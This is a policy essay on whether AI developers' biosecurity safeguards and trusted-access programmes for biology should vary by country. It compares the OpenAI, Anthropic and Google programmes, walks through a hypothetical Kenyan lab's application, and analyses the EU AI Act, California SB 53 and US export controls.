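The argument from legitimacy is strongest when a rule affects only the country that makes it. If Brazil wants its students to get fuller answers to harmless questions about toxins, other countries have little reason to object. But a Brazilian rule that allowed dangerous answers could expose people in France to an outbreak, and they have no vote in Brazil either. The lack of consent is then as much an objection to the loose rule as to the strict one, and neither legislature can claim to speak for everyone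 affected.

A Brazilian law permitting an experiment does not oblige an American company to help with it, and the company's refusal does not prohibit the scientist from doing the work without the model. This argument is weaker if only a few companies offer models capable of advanced biology and all of them apply the same foreign standard. A single developer's decision could then affect her research almost as much as a law would, and she would have less opportunity to challenge it.

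### Serving one's own citizens first

Governments may also want different safeguards out of self-interest. A state that sees advanced AI as a source of power will want its own scientists to have the best biological models and its rivals to have weaker ones. Writers at Harvard's Belfer Center recommend that government-authorised auditors enforce biological safeguards in American frontier models, without sacrificing the "technological dominance" that they think strengthens US security. They would establish safeguards at home, then extend them abroad through treaties and shared technical standards.

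US research policy already distinguishes between countries in a similar way. In July 2026 the White House released a policy against high-risk life-science research. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models that could help design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. The government made an even broader distinction in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

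The case is strongest when the feared attacker is a government. A state weapons programme has trained staff, equipment and materials, so defences that might stop a lone attacker offer little protection against it, and the country's police will not interfere. US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and Anthropic cites this assessment in explaining its limits on Fable 5. If a country has such a programme, knowing that a request came from there gives a developer some information about risk that the text of the request may not.

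But a user's country usually provides very little information about the risk they pose. Suppose a country has 100,000 life scientists, of whom 100 work on weapons. Blocking the whole country excludes 999 other scientists for every weapons scientist, and the weapons scientists may have the most help getting around the block. In September 2026 Anthropic described cases of researchers in unsupported regions who had reached its models by concealing where they were. In one case, Anthropic grew more suspicious because a funding application appeared to come from civilian researchers, while the work was to take place at a military institute. The institute was more informative than the country could have been. Even after investigating, Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

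If the United States reserves the most capable biological models for its own scientists, it also gives other governments a reason to do the same with theirs. Scientists in allied countries could then lose access to both American models and other countries' models, and the virologist in Lyon would be worse off even though nobody suspected her of anything.

### Honest scientists in excluded countries

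The clearest drawback of country-based rules is that they exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *AI for Science Program Official Rules* (2026) govern a programme that gives researchers free credits for using the company's models. Legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria and three Russian-occupied areas of Ukraine cannot take part. Applications also undergo a biosecurity assessment, but a researcher who legally resides in Sudan is ineligible even if their project is harmless and would pass, while a Sudanese colleague who legally resides in Kenya could apply.

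The programme awards credits rather than looser safeguards, and sanctions and export controls may explain much of the list. But it still shows what happens when eligibility depends on country. The researcher in Sudan misses out on credits because of her government or its relations with Washington, neither of which she can do much about. Stricter settings for countries with weak DNA screening would treat her similarly, because she would get fewer answers because of suppliers she may never have used.

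Defenders of country rules can reply that a developer knows little else about its users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that safety training teaches a model to judge a request's legitimacy from what the user has typed, and a user's country is at least a fact from outside the conversation. However, the paper proposes verifying facts about the user, and a scientist's employer or her laboratory's safety record is much more relevant to her purpose than her country is.

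Some organisations have started to work out which facts should determine access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk and its user's legitimacy, with guidance on verification. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers an institution's governance, biosafety and security controls before giving it a less restricted service. Such tests match risk more closely than a list of countries does, but they can be unfair in some of the same ways. OpenAI's programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and a small laboratory in a poor country may have neither an agreement nor the money for the controls it needs to qualify.

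## The case for a common minimum with wider access for vetted researchers

A developer can also combine the two approaches by blocking the most dangerous content for every user in every country and giving fuller answers on dual-use biology to people whose institution and purpose it has checked. SecureBio would have the dual-use prompts in its test refused for the public and answered for verified researchers. The virologists in Lyon and Texas would get the same help if their laboratories passed the same checks.

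A common minimum prevents attackers from evading safeguards by moving to a country with a looser filter, which matters because outbreaks and information cross borders. Developers would then vet researchers by their employer and laboratory rather than their country, which is a poor guide to their purpose. But this works only if developers can recognise trustworthy institutions, including in countries they know little about.

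### Intent in expert work

In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It had been investigating cases that included scientists using its models to redesign toxins. Its classifier allowed most of that work, as intended, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from learning to make known weapons, and these scientists were experts working on new compounds. A stricter classifier would also have blocked drug research that uses the same methods.

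Anthropic therefore wants developers to check the account and the institution behind it. It would keep filters for the highest-risk content and use trusted access for beneficial work outside that category.

Its cases are good evidence that a classifier cannot sort experts by intention, but weaker evidence that vetting can. A researcher who hides a project's purpose from a model can also hide it from a reviewer, and some researchers, like most of those at Biopreparat, do not know the purpose themselves. A developer can also withhold the capability from everyone, as Anthropic nearly did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked.

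### The programmes on offer

OpenAI has four relevant programmes and Anthropic has one. The table combines information from three OpenAI pages (the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application criteria in *Request access*, and the announcement in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*) with both companies' other descriptions of their programmes.

| Programme | Who may apply | What the developer checks | What approval unlocks | Countries |
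|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that already have a service agreement | Biosafety, security and governance; intended use | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | None named |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations, with or without an existing account | Identity, affiliation and authority to sign; research purpose; controls on staff | Use of OpenAI's general models for approved biology work | None named |
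| OpenAI: GPT‑Rosalind | Organisations doing research with a clear public benefit | Government ID; governance; a named person responsible for safety; security | OpenAI's specialised life-science model | United States at launch, later worldwide |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Teams building defensive tools; selected governments | Public benefit and qualifications; for governments, an approved health or biodefence mission | GPT‑Rosalind, with OpenAI paying for the developers' access | Developers worldwide; governments of the US and allied partners |
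| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | The individuals and organisations applying, in partnership with the US government | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research | US organisations in September 2026, with wider access planned |

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a minimum set of safeguards that applies to everyone, including vetted users, although neither promises that its minimum matches the other's. In the Special Access Program, OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks and still monitors for abuse. Anthropic adjusts the life-science safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for members of its own programme but leaves its other safeguards in place.

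Trusted Access for Biology Research covers the widest range of work. Its approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, supervised teaching, regulatory work and investors' assessments of life-science companies. OpenAI directs organisations that want its most capable biological model to GPT‑Rosalind instead. An institution might therefore have ordinary access, trusted access to the general models, or access to the specialised model, which requires more demanding checks.

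Anthropic's programme also covers its Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology, but the main attraction is Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had the model design proteins to attach to 12 biological targets and sent the designs to outside organisations for testing. It reported that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. These are the developer's own figures, but if they are roughly right, scientists outside the programme are missing a useful research tool.

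Anthropic separately verifies scientists around the world for a subscription plan that began with 10,000 free or discounted seats. An applicant must be a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a laboratory) or the equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution. Once verified, applicants can add their researchers. The plan does not loosen the biology safeguards, so a light check may be enough. But it shows that the company can confirm a scientist's job in many countries. Anthropic currently lacks a worldwide process for deciding whom to trust with more dangerous help.

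Google DeepMind offers access through partnerships. In July 2026 it announced a "bioresilience" initiative with Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google was expanding access to its models and agents for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, and had built more than 15 partnerships over the previous year. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, trusted researchers would use DeepMind's latest models to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. Neither report describes a public application route like OpenAI's, so it is harder to tell what an outside laboratory would have to prove or whether its country would matter.

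### GPT‑Rosalind from April to October 2026

GPT‑Rosalind shows how the countries covered by a trusted-access programme can change while its tests stay much the same. OpenAI released the model, which is built for work such as drug discovery, genomics and protein engineering, as a research preview on 16 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), access was for qualified business customers "in the U.S. to start". Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among them.

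OpenAI said it was vetting customers to get the model to the organisations best placed to improve human health while keeping strong safeguards against misuse. It did not say why it was beginning with American organisations, though the words "to start" suggest that it already expected to go further. A company might begin at home because it can support its first customers more easily there, or because it wants to settle questions of export law before selling abroad. Starting with American organisations is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI considered foreign laboratories more dangerous.

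OpenAI first opened GPT‑Rosalind to developers abroad through Rosalind Biodefense, which launched in late May, according to Hindustan Times. Qualified developers anywhere in the world could apply for sponsored access to the model and help launching their tools, for work such as epidemiological modelling, early detection and screening. Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and companies with a public mission were eligible. The first partners included the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that aims to develop vaccines against new epidemic threats within 100 days.

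OpenAI treated governments differently. It extended access to "select U.S. government and allied partners" with approved public-health or biodefence missions, but did not define "allied". A non-profit in a country that the U.S. government does not consider an ally could apply for access to build an outbreak-warning tool, while that country's health ministry might be unable to get access to the same model.

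Between that launch and early September, OpenAI opened GPT‑Rosalind itself to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* names the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk as part of the expansion. OpenAI also began offering a workspace that it manages for qualified organisations without an enterprise account. On 11 September it ended the research preview and confirmed that access was global, with published prices to take effect on 5 October.

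OpenAI used the same three principles for admission in April and at the global expansion: research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access with good security. It removed the country limit without announcing a new test to replace it. By September, a virologist in Lyon who was ineligible in April could apply through her institution on the same stated terms as one in Texas.

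How much she had lost in the meantime is uncertain. OpenAI compared an updated GPT‑Rosalind with its general model GPT‑5.5 on several of its own tests. The specialised model scored 27.5 per cent against 25.1 in medicinal chemistry, 21.6 against 20.4 in genomics and quantitative biology, and 63.2 against 55.8 on help with real laboratory protocols. These gains are useful but fairly small. However, the tests measure ability, and a scientist whose main problem is refusals may benefit more from looser safeguards than from a slightly better model. On the day of the April launch, OpenAI also gave all users a free add-on that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific tools and databases, so laboratories outside the United States got some of the new features immediately.

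### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

A government can negotiate access for an institution of its own. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the lab as part of a strategy to create specialised AI institutions outside existing departments.

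The UK government put £100 million into the AI Biosecurity Lab. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* reprints the official description of the companies' contributions. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind's commitment is less firm, as it "will look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini models and specialised scientific models. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports the Gemini access as settled, which goes further than the official wording.

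Anthropic's part is the most relevant to geography, because seven weeks earlier Mythos 5.1 had been available only to a set of American organisations. The announcement commits Anthropic to some form of vetted access for an institution outside the United States. It does not prove that the company has opened its strongest biological service abroad, because "trusted model access" could mean Mythos 5.1 or a less capable model with looser settings.

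The lab plans to work with Britain's national biosecurity centres, universities and life-science companies. If it shares its access with these partners, a virologist at a small British university might eventually benefit, because the lab could provide the security staff and legal agreements that her department lacks. Other countries could copy this model, but few have £100 million for it or as much influence with AI developers. If trusted access spreads mainly through deals between governments and developers, scientists' chances of getting it will depend on their governments' money and connections, even though developers formally vet institutions.

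### A virology group in Kenya applies

A hypothetical application shows how this can happen without any agreement between governments. A professor at a public university in Kenya leads a group of eight who study viruses carried by mosquitoes. They want help developing a cheap diagnostic test, but OpenAI's safeguards keep interrupting them. The professor applies for Trusted Access for Biology Research, whose terms don't mention Kenya.

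The group should meet the purpose requirement, because OpenAI accepts diagnostic development as a use and research on local diseases fits a university's mission. The professor can describe the project in detail and send further documents if OpenAI asks.

The university has no contract with OpenAI. This would rule the group out of the Special Access Program, which requires a service agreement and an application through an account representative. It would not stop the group from applying for Trusted Access, because applicants can leave out the customer number and accept OpenAI's standard agreement.

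The professor can prove her identity and her post, but she also needs authority to commit the university. Its lawyers find that the university must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses the university's access in breach of the terms. OpenAI exempts government bodies that the law prohibits from making such a promise. If Kenyan law does not prohibit it, the university must agree, and its lawyers may refuse to accept that liability to a foreign company so that eight people can have access. If they refuse, the application will fail before anyone has considered biosecurity.

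**Controls on staff.** OpenAI wants a misconduct policy and a way to report concerns, which the university probably has. It also wants basic protection against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, duties divided among people with special privileges, and background checks where appropriate. In a group this small, the professor may approve the accounts, manage them and supervise the people who use them. She would need someone elsewhere in the university to take over part of that work.

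The university must name a responsible person to watch for insider threats and oversee how the group uses its access. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. A large drug company can give this job to its security department. At the university, it might fall to the professor who runs the group, who would have to monitor her own work, or to a junior colleague who reports to her.

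The university must confirm that all its answers are true, and a false one is a serious breach of contract. Even so, a university could lose its chance of approval by admitting that it has no regular access reviews, when a careless claim to have them might have been accepted. OpenAI can ask for evidence, so the risk of rewarding false answers depends largely on how often it does.

If the group applied for GPT‑Rosalind, it would face a government ID check and stricter security requirements, including giving each person only the access they need and removing it promptly when they leave. OpenAI's managed workspace could make some of these requirements easier to meet. The group might not be able to afford the model once OpenAI begins charging, but it could seek sponsorship from Rosalind Biodefense if its test would help detect outbreaks.

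At Anthropic, the professor would qualify for the discounted plan for scientists and could add her group to it, but they would still be using Opus-class models for biology. They could not have joined the first organisations using Mythos 5.1, however good their controls were, because all of those organisations were American.

An eight-person laboratory in Texas would have to meet the same conditions at OpenAI, but it is more likely to belong to a university with a research-security office and lawyers who are used to American technology contracts. A large public-health institute in Brazil may have those as well, and could meet the conditions more easily than a small American college. The obstacle is a lack of administrative resources, which is often, but not always, linked to the country a laboratory is in.

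### Large institutions and their insiders

Requirements like these have a purpose, because an approved account can get help that OpenAI would refuse to the public, so a stolen password or a dishonest employee could do more damage. But OpenAI is partly measuring how well an institution can document its controls, and a laboratory with poor paperwork can still have careful staff who have known each other for years. A company can also employ someone dangerous despite having an excellent compliance department.

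Developers could reduce the bias without dropping the checks. OpenAI's managed workspace, for example, moves some of the technical burden from the applicant to the developer. A regional health body could hold the agreement, review the accounts and report incidents on behalf of several small laboratories. Developers could also ask less of applicants who want only moderately sensitive help, in line with the tiers of access that NTI proposes. These measures would not help a group that cannot find anyone to vouch for it.

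The objection from misuse is more serious. Limiting an answer to fewer people reduces risk even when the vetting is useless, because fewer people can misuse it. In a made-up example where one person in a million would misuse the answer, a service with a million biology users has one such person on average, and a programme with 10,000 members has 0.01. Much of the protection may therefore come from the programme's small size. That protection shrinks as developers admit more people, which both OpenAI and Anthropic want to do.

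Many members of a vetted programme have training, equipment and access to biological materials that ordinary users lack. If that made each of them 100 times as likely to succeed in causing harm, it would cancel the entire benefit of admitting fewer people. Experts may need the model less than novices do, which would lower the risk it adds, although Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Under these assumptions, the programme is safer than an open service only if vetting rejects people with bad intentions at a higher rate than honest ones, or if monitoring catches those who get through.

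OpenAI's checks seem better suited to a rogue employee than to a rogue institution. Access reviews and a named security lead can help an honest university discover that one of its researchers is misusing an account, but they are much less useful if the university's leaders approve of the misuse. A military institute working on a weapon could have strict access controls, a loyal security officer and genuine identity documents. The requirement that research have a clear public benefit is more relevant, but applicants describe their own work, and one developing a vaccine can truthfully describe a public benefit even if the work also has a military use.

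A government may know things about an institution that no company can discover, which is a good reason to involve one in vetting, as Anthropic has done. But this also gives the government influence over which foreign scientists get help. If American officials advise against admitting institutions from a rival country, the programme may exclude that country's scientists without a formal rule. The advice will sometimes rest on intelligence about a weapons programme and sometimes on trade policy or diplomatic relations, and a rejected scientist would have no obvious way to find out which.

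Monitoring after approval can partly make up for weak vetting because it covers what people do with their access, but much depends on who does it. OpenAI watches for abuse itself but also relies on the institution's own lead. Anthropic is introducing a system for business customers that keeps their data in their own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to them. If the company used that arrangement for trusted biology access, customers could protect confidential research without giving up automatic detection, but a dishonest customer would, by default, be responsible for reviewing evidence of its own misuse.

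### Less consistent testing

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, finds that evaluations of biological risk have focused largely on standard deployment. Settings that could change a model's risk substantially, including trusted-access programmes, "receive less consistent attention". Evaluating the risks of trusted access is the first of the report's five priorities for meeting developers' EU duties.

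This is a group of specialists' judgement of the whole field, and some developers do better than it might suggest. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could help create chemical or biological weapons. Experts tried to elicit dangerous help, and the company also ran automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessor but still below the next risk tier in the company's safety policy.

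Such tests measure what the model could do for someone who has access, but not whether the right people get access. To test that, a developer could commission applications from invented institutions and count how many its reviewers approve. It could ask a trusted scientist to behave suspiciously, within safe limits, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice. It could also publish approval rates by country and by size of institution, which would show whether groups like the one in Kenya are failing and at which step.

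Such results matter most when a developer treats restricted access as a reason for less concern. Axios reports that Google classes expanded access for trusted partners as low-risk under its safety framework. That may be correct for a few well-known research institutes, but it becomes harder to assume as a programme grows from 15 partnerships to hundreds of laboratories, many of which the developer knows only from their applications.

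## Whether the laws require different safeguards

The EU and several American states now have laws on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Developers would have to run different configurations if one law required a classifier to block an answer and another required the model to give it. Such conflicts are rare, because most of these laws require developers to assess the danger, reduce it and disclose what they did, and leave the settings to the company. A developer that judges its trusted partners to be low-risk may still have to defend that judgement to a regulator.

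### Which law is the strictest

A developer that wants to follow the strictest law everywhere has to decide which law that is, and the answer depends on the measure.

The EU's AI Act covers the most models. It places extra duties on systemic-risk models, which are those with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also add models to the group. The laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26 operations, ten times as many.

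*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California.

The largest fines are in the EU, which can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The 7 per cent maximum is for banned uses of AI.) California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois up to $3 million for a repeated violation. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore owe up to $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California for a similar failure.

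These differences affect how much a developer must prove and what it pays if it fails, but not which virology questions its classifier should block. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Law or code | In force | What triggers the duty | Is biology named? | Safeguard or process? | Territorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | A systemic-risk model | Only in a recital | Process: test, mitigate, report, secure | Models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based |
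| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published July 2025; voluntary | Signing, for the same models | Yes | Process, with safeguards as examples | As the Act, but counts less protected versions of a model |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; main duties need revenue above $500 million | Yes | Process: publish a framework and follow it | No geographic limit on where the harm occurs |
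| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Yes | Process | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As California | Yes | Process, with a yearly audit | No geographic limit on where the harm occurs |
| US export controls | Long-standing | Release of controlled information to a foreign person | Yes | Neither: a licence to share | Follows nationality, inside and outside the US |
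| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Offering a service to the public in China | Not in the Measures | Process and banned content; a related document sets refusal rates | Services to the public in mainland China |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | "High-impact" uses and very large models | No | Process: risk review | Includes conduct abroad that affects Korean users |
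| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | None; developers volunteer models for testing | – | Neither | – |

Levi and colleagues report that New York's law has a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Those figures match the bill the legislature first passed in 2025 and may predate amendments that brought the law closer to California's, where the threshold is 50 people.

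The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. They give a developer almost no reason to treat users in Chicago and Los Angeles differently. But they may not last, because the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

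### Duties without settings

*Article 55* of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, imposes four duties on the provider of a systemic-risk model. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The article does not mention refusals or classifiers.

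The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, is more specific. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one of four risks that every signatory must examine. It requires safeguards to be "appropriate" and to hold up against people trying to defeat them. It lists filters on inputs and outputs, trained refusals and access for vetted users only as examples.

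The Code still limits what a developer can release. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, decide which risks are acceptable, add a safety margin, and release a model only if it meets these criteria. It must also send a detailed justification to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Because each signatory sets its own criteria, thresholds can differ between companies.

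The American state laws leave even more to the developer. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from California and New York.

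According to CEPA, developers of high-impact systems in South Korea file a risk review with the science ministry and can choose whether to seek outside certification. Officials do most of their checking after a system is on the market.

China comes closest to setting a numerical standard. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document for companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public. Under it, a service should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The questions to refuse mainly concern political content and discrimination, so this is not a biological standard. The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework covers biological weapons, but it is voluntary and sets no comparable thresholds. TC260-003 nevertheless shows that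 a regulator can set a minimum refusal rate and also limit false refusals.

Apart from that Chinese limit, none of the laws in the table gives scientists a right to an answer. A developer can therefore usually satisfy a looser law by following a stricter one, even where the two define the danger differently. SB 53, for example, excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The EU Code has no such exclusion in its description of biological risk, which includes significantly lowering the barriers to an attack. A model that only gathered scattered public facts for a novice might therefore count as a risk under the EU Code but not under SB 53. Blocking such answers everywhere would comply with both, but it would cause some false refusals in California.

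A developer can combine reporting deadlines in the same way. The Code allows ten days for an incident involving a death and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that reports every incident within two days will meet these deadlines and the 72-hour ones. However, California and Illinois require it to warn the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent risk to life.

The freedom to choose settings makes the regulators' job harder. GovAI's October 2026 report found that the AI Office cannot easily compare biological risk evaluations, because providers use different methods, baselines and formats. The Office also has limited information about how providers respond to worrying findings before and after release. The report's nine recommendations include having providers link each capability threshold to a named response and report uplift in a standard format. Some of the changes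 would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

European regulators could become more prescriptive. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. Once the Office can run the same test on different providers' models, it could ask why one provider's safeguards do worse than another's, which might lead to an informal pass mark even if the law never sets one.

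These duties may not apply to specialised biological models at all. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that the EU's rules leave some highly capable models unregulated because those models are not general-purpose. SB 53 similarly covers only models with broad training data and general uses. The gap is narrower when a developer makes a life-science model by fine-tuning its general one, because the Code treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as the same model.

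### Strong safeguards in the EU and weaker ones elsewhere

Suppose a provider uses the same weights to offer a systemic-risk model with strong biological safeguards in France and weak ones in Brazil. Whether this satisfies Article 55 depends on the wording of its second duty, which requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources".

On a narrow reading, "at Union level" limits the duty to the service used in the EU. In the copy kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the opening article describes the Act's purpose as protecting people from harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The provider could argue that its Brazilian service is a matter for Brazil, whose legislature may have weighed research against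 safety differently.

On a broad reading, "at Union level" describes where the harm occurs, regardless of where the model was used. An attacker in Brazil could use the service with weaker safeguards to start an outbreak that reached Portugal. That would be a risk at Union level with a source outside the Union, and the duty expressly includes sources. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, which may happen entirely in California, so the duty must extend to activities outside the EU.

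The IAPP's point does little to help the provider, because the provider's model is on the EU market and the Act attaches the duty to the model, which is the same in both countries. The Code supports this view. It generally defines "model" to include all the versions that together create the systemic risk, among them advanced versions with few or no safeguards and versions in wide use. Signatories must also tell the AI Office how the versions they sell or use differ in their safeguards.

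A provider could reply that a voluntary code cannot widen the Act. It could also argue that a version offered only in Brazil is not on "the market", which in EU law means the EU market. But the Code's reporting duty also covers versions in use, and the Code defines use to include use by anyone.

The broad reading fits the text better for contagious pathogens. For a toxin whose effects would stay in Brazil, the narrow reading gives a more sensible result, because there may be no significant effect on the EU to mitigate. The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on which reading is correct, and the Commission has been able to fine providers over these duties only since August 2026.

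Even the broad reading does not require identical safeguards, but the provider must count the risk from Brazil and show that the total is acceptable. Suppose, as an invented example, that the well-protected European service adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that someone causes an outbreak in the EU. The weaker service elsewhere adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of an outbreak, and half of those outbreaks would reach the EU.

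| Reading | Risk the provider must count | Yearly chance of an outbreak in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | European service only | 1 in 100,000 |
| Broad | Both services | About 11 in 100,000 |

If the provider had set its limit at 5 in 100,000, it would meet that limit on the narrow reading but not on the broad one. Strengthening the European safeguards would not help, since almost all the risk comes from the service outside Europe. The provider would have to tighten that service or justify a higher limit.

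This makes some kinds of variation easier to defend than others. Weak default safeguards for millions of users abroad could account for most of the estimated risk. A programme for a few hundred vetted American researchers would probably add much less, provided the vetting worked. But the AI Office might not learn much about such a programme, because the Code lets signatories redact their reports where national security laws require it.

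The broad reading also gives providers an odd incentive to train separate models for different markets. If a provider changes only a classifier threshold between countries, it still has one model, and the Act applies to it. If it trained a separate model for Brazil and never offered it in the EU, the Act would probably not apply to that model. The cheapest way to vary safeguards by country therefore leaves the provider with the most to explain to EU regulators, although few companies would train a second frontier model to avoid a report.

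### Promises under SB 53

In California, the safeguards the law requires depend mainly on what the developer has promised. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state can fine a developer just for breaking its framework.

If a developer's framework promises real-time classifiers on every deployment of any model above a certain biological threshold, turning them off in Brazil would break that promise. If the framework instead promises safeguards in proportion to the risk of each deployment, the developer could use a looser setting in Brazil, as long as it had assessed the risk there and followed its own procedure. The scope of a framework that doesn't mention geography could be disputed, but a promise about a model, with no exceptions, most naturally covers that model everywhere.

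The developer must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. A company that advertised its classifiers on a worldwide website while running weaker ones in some countries could violate this rule even if its framework allowed the difference. The law protects good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

A developer could argue in its defence that California has no authority over a service in Brazil. American courts are often reluctant to apply a state's law to conduct elsewhere, and SB 53 does not expressly cover foreign deployments. But the law defines catastrophic risk by the number of people harmed or the damage done, and deployment as making a model available to a third party, with no territorial limit in either definition. A company headquartered in San Francisco would also probably write its framework, choose its settings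 and publish its statements there, so the state could argue that it was penalising the company for breaking a promise made in California.

On either view, the developer can solve the problem by amending its framework to allow regional settings, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore permits safeguards to vary by country but makes the variation hard to keep secret. It also gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, because a framework with few specific commitments is harder to breach.

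Illinois's law will make it harder for developers to hide differences in safeguards between countries. Auditors must report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report. If an auditor found that a setting used in Brazil contradicted the developer's framework, this could become public without a leak or a lawsuit, though an auditor who looked only at the American service could easily miss it.

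### Export controls that follow nationality

Export controls are the clearest example of a law that can require companies to treat users differently. When someone in the United States releases controlled information to a foreign national in the country, the law treats it as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an American scientist and a Canadian scientist share an office in Texas, a company might need permission to show the Canadian what it had shown the American.

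*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with civilian and military uses, including proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, including information about biological agents designed or modified as weapons.

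Neither set of rules covers all of biology. Both exclude some publicly available information, and the Commerce rules also exclude fundamental research. Confidential test results generally do not qualify for these exclusions. A model's answer may not qualify either, even if its training data were entirely public, because the answer can combine facts in a way that no published source has.

The Commerce rules are more flexible than the military rules. They require no licence to share certain biological technologies with members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The military rules have some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. A developer must usually get authorisation before sharing such information with any foreign person.

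Bloomfield and colleagues think a developer could be responsible for an export if its model gave controlled information to foreign users. The developer can avoid much of this risk by blocking such answers for everyone, as a common minimum is already meant to do. Nationality matters more as a trusted-access programme gives fuller answers. France belongs to the Australia Group, so the virologist in Lyon might receive some controlled information under the Commerce rules without a licence. The professor in Kenya might need a licence for the same answer because Kenya is not a member. A Kenyan researcher who joined the laboratory in Texas might also need one.

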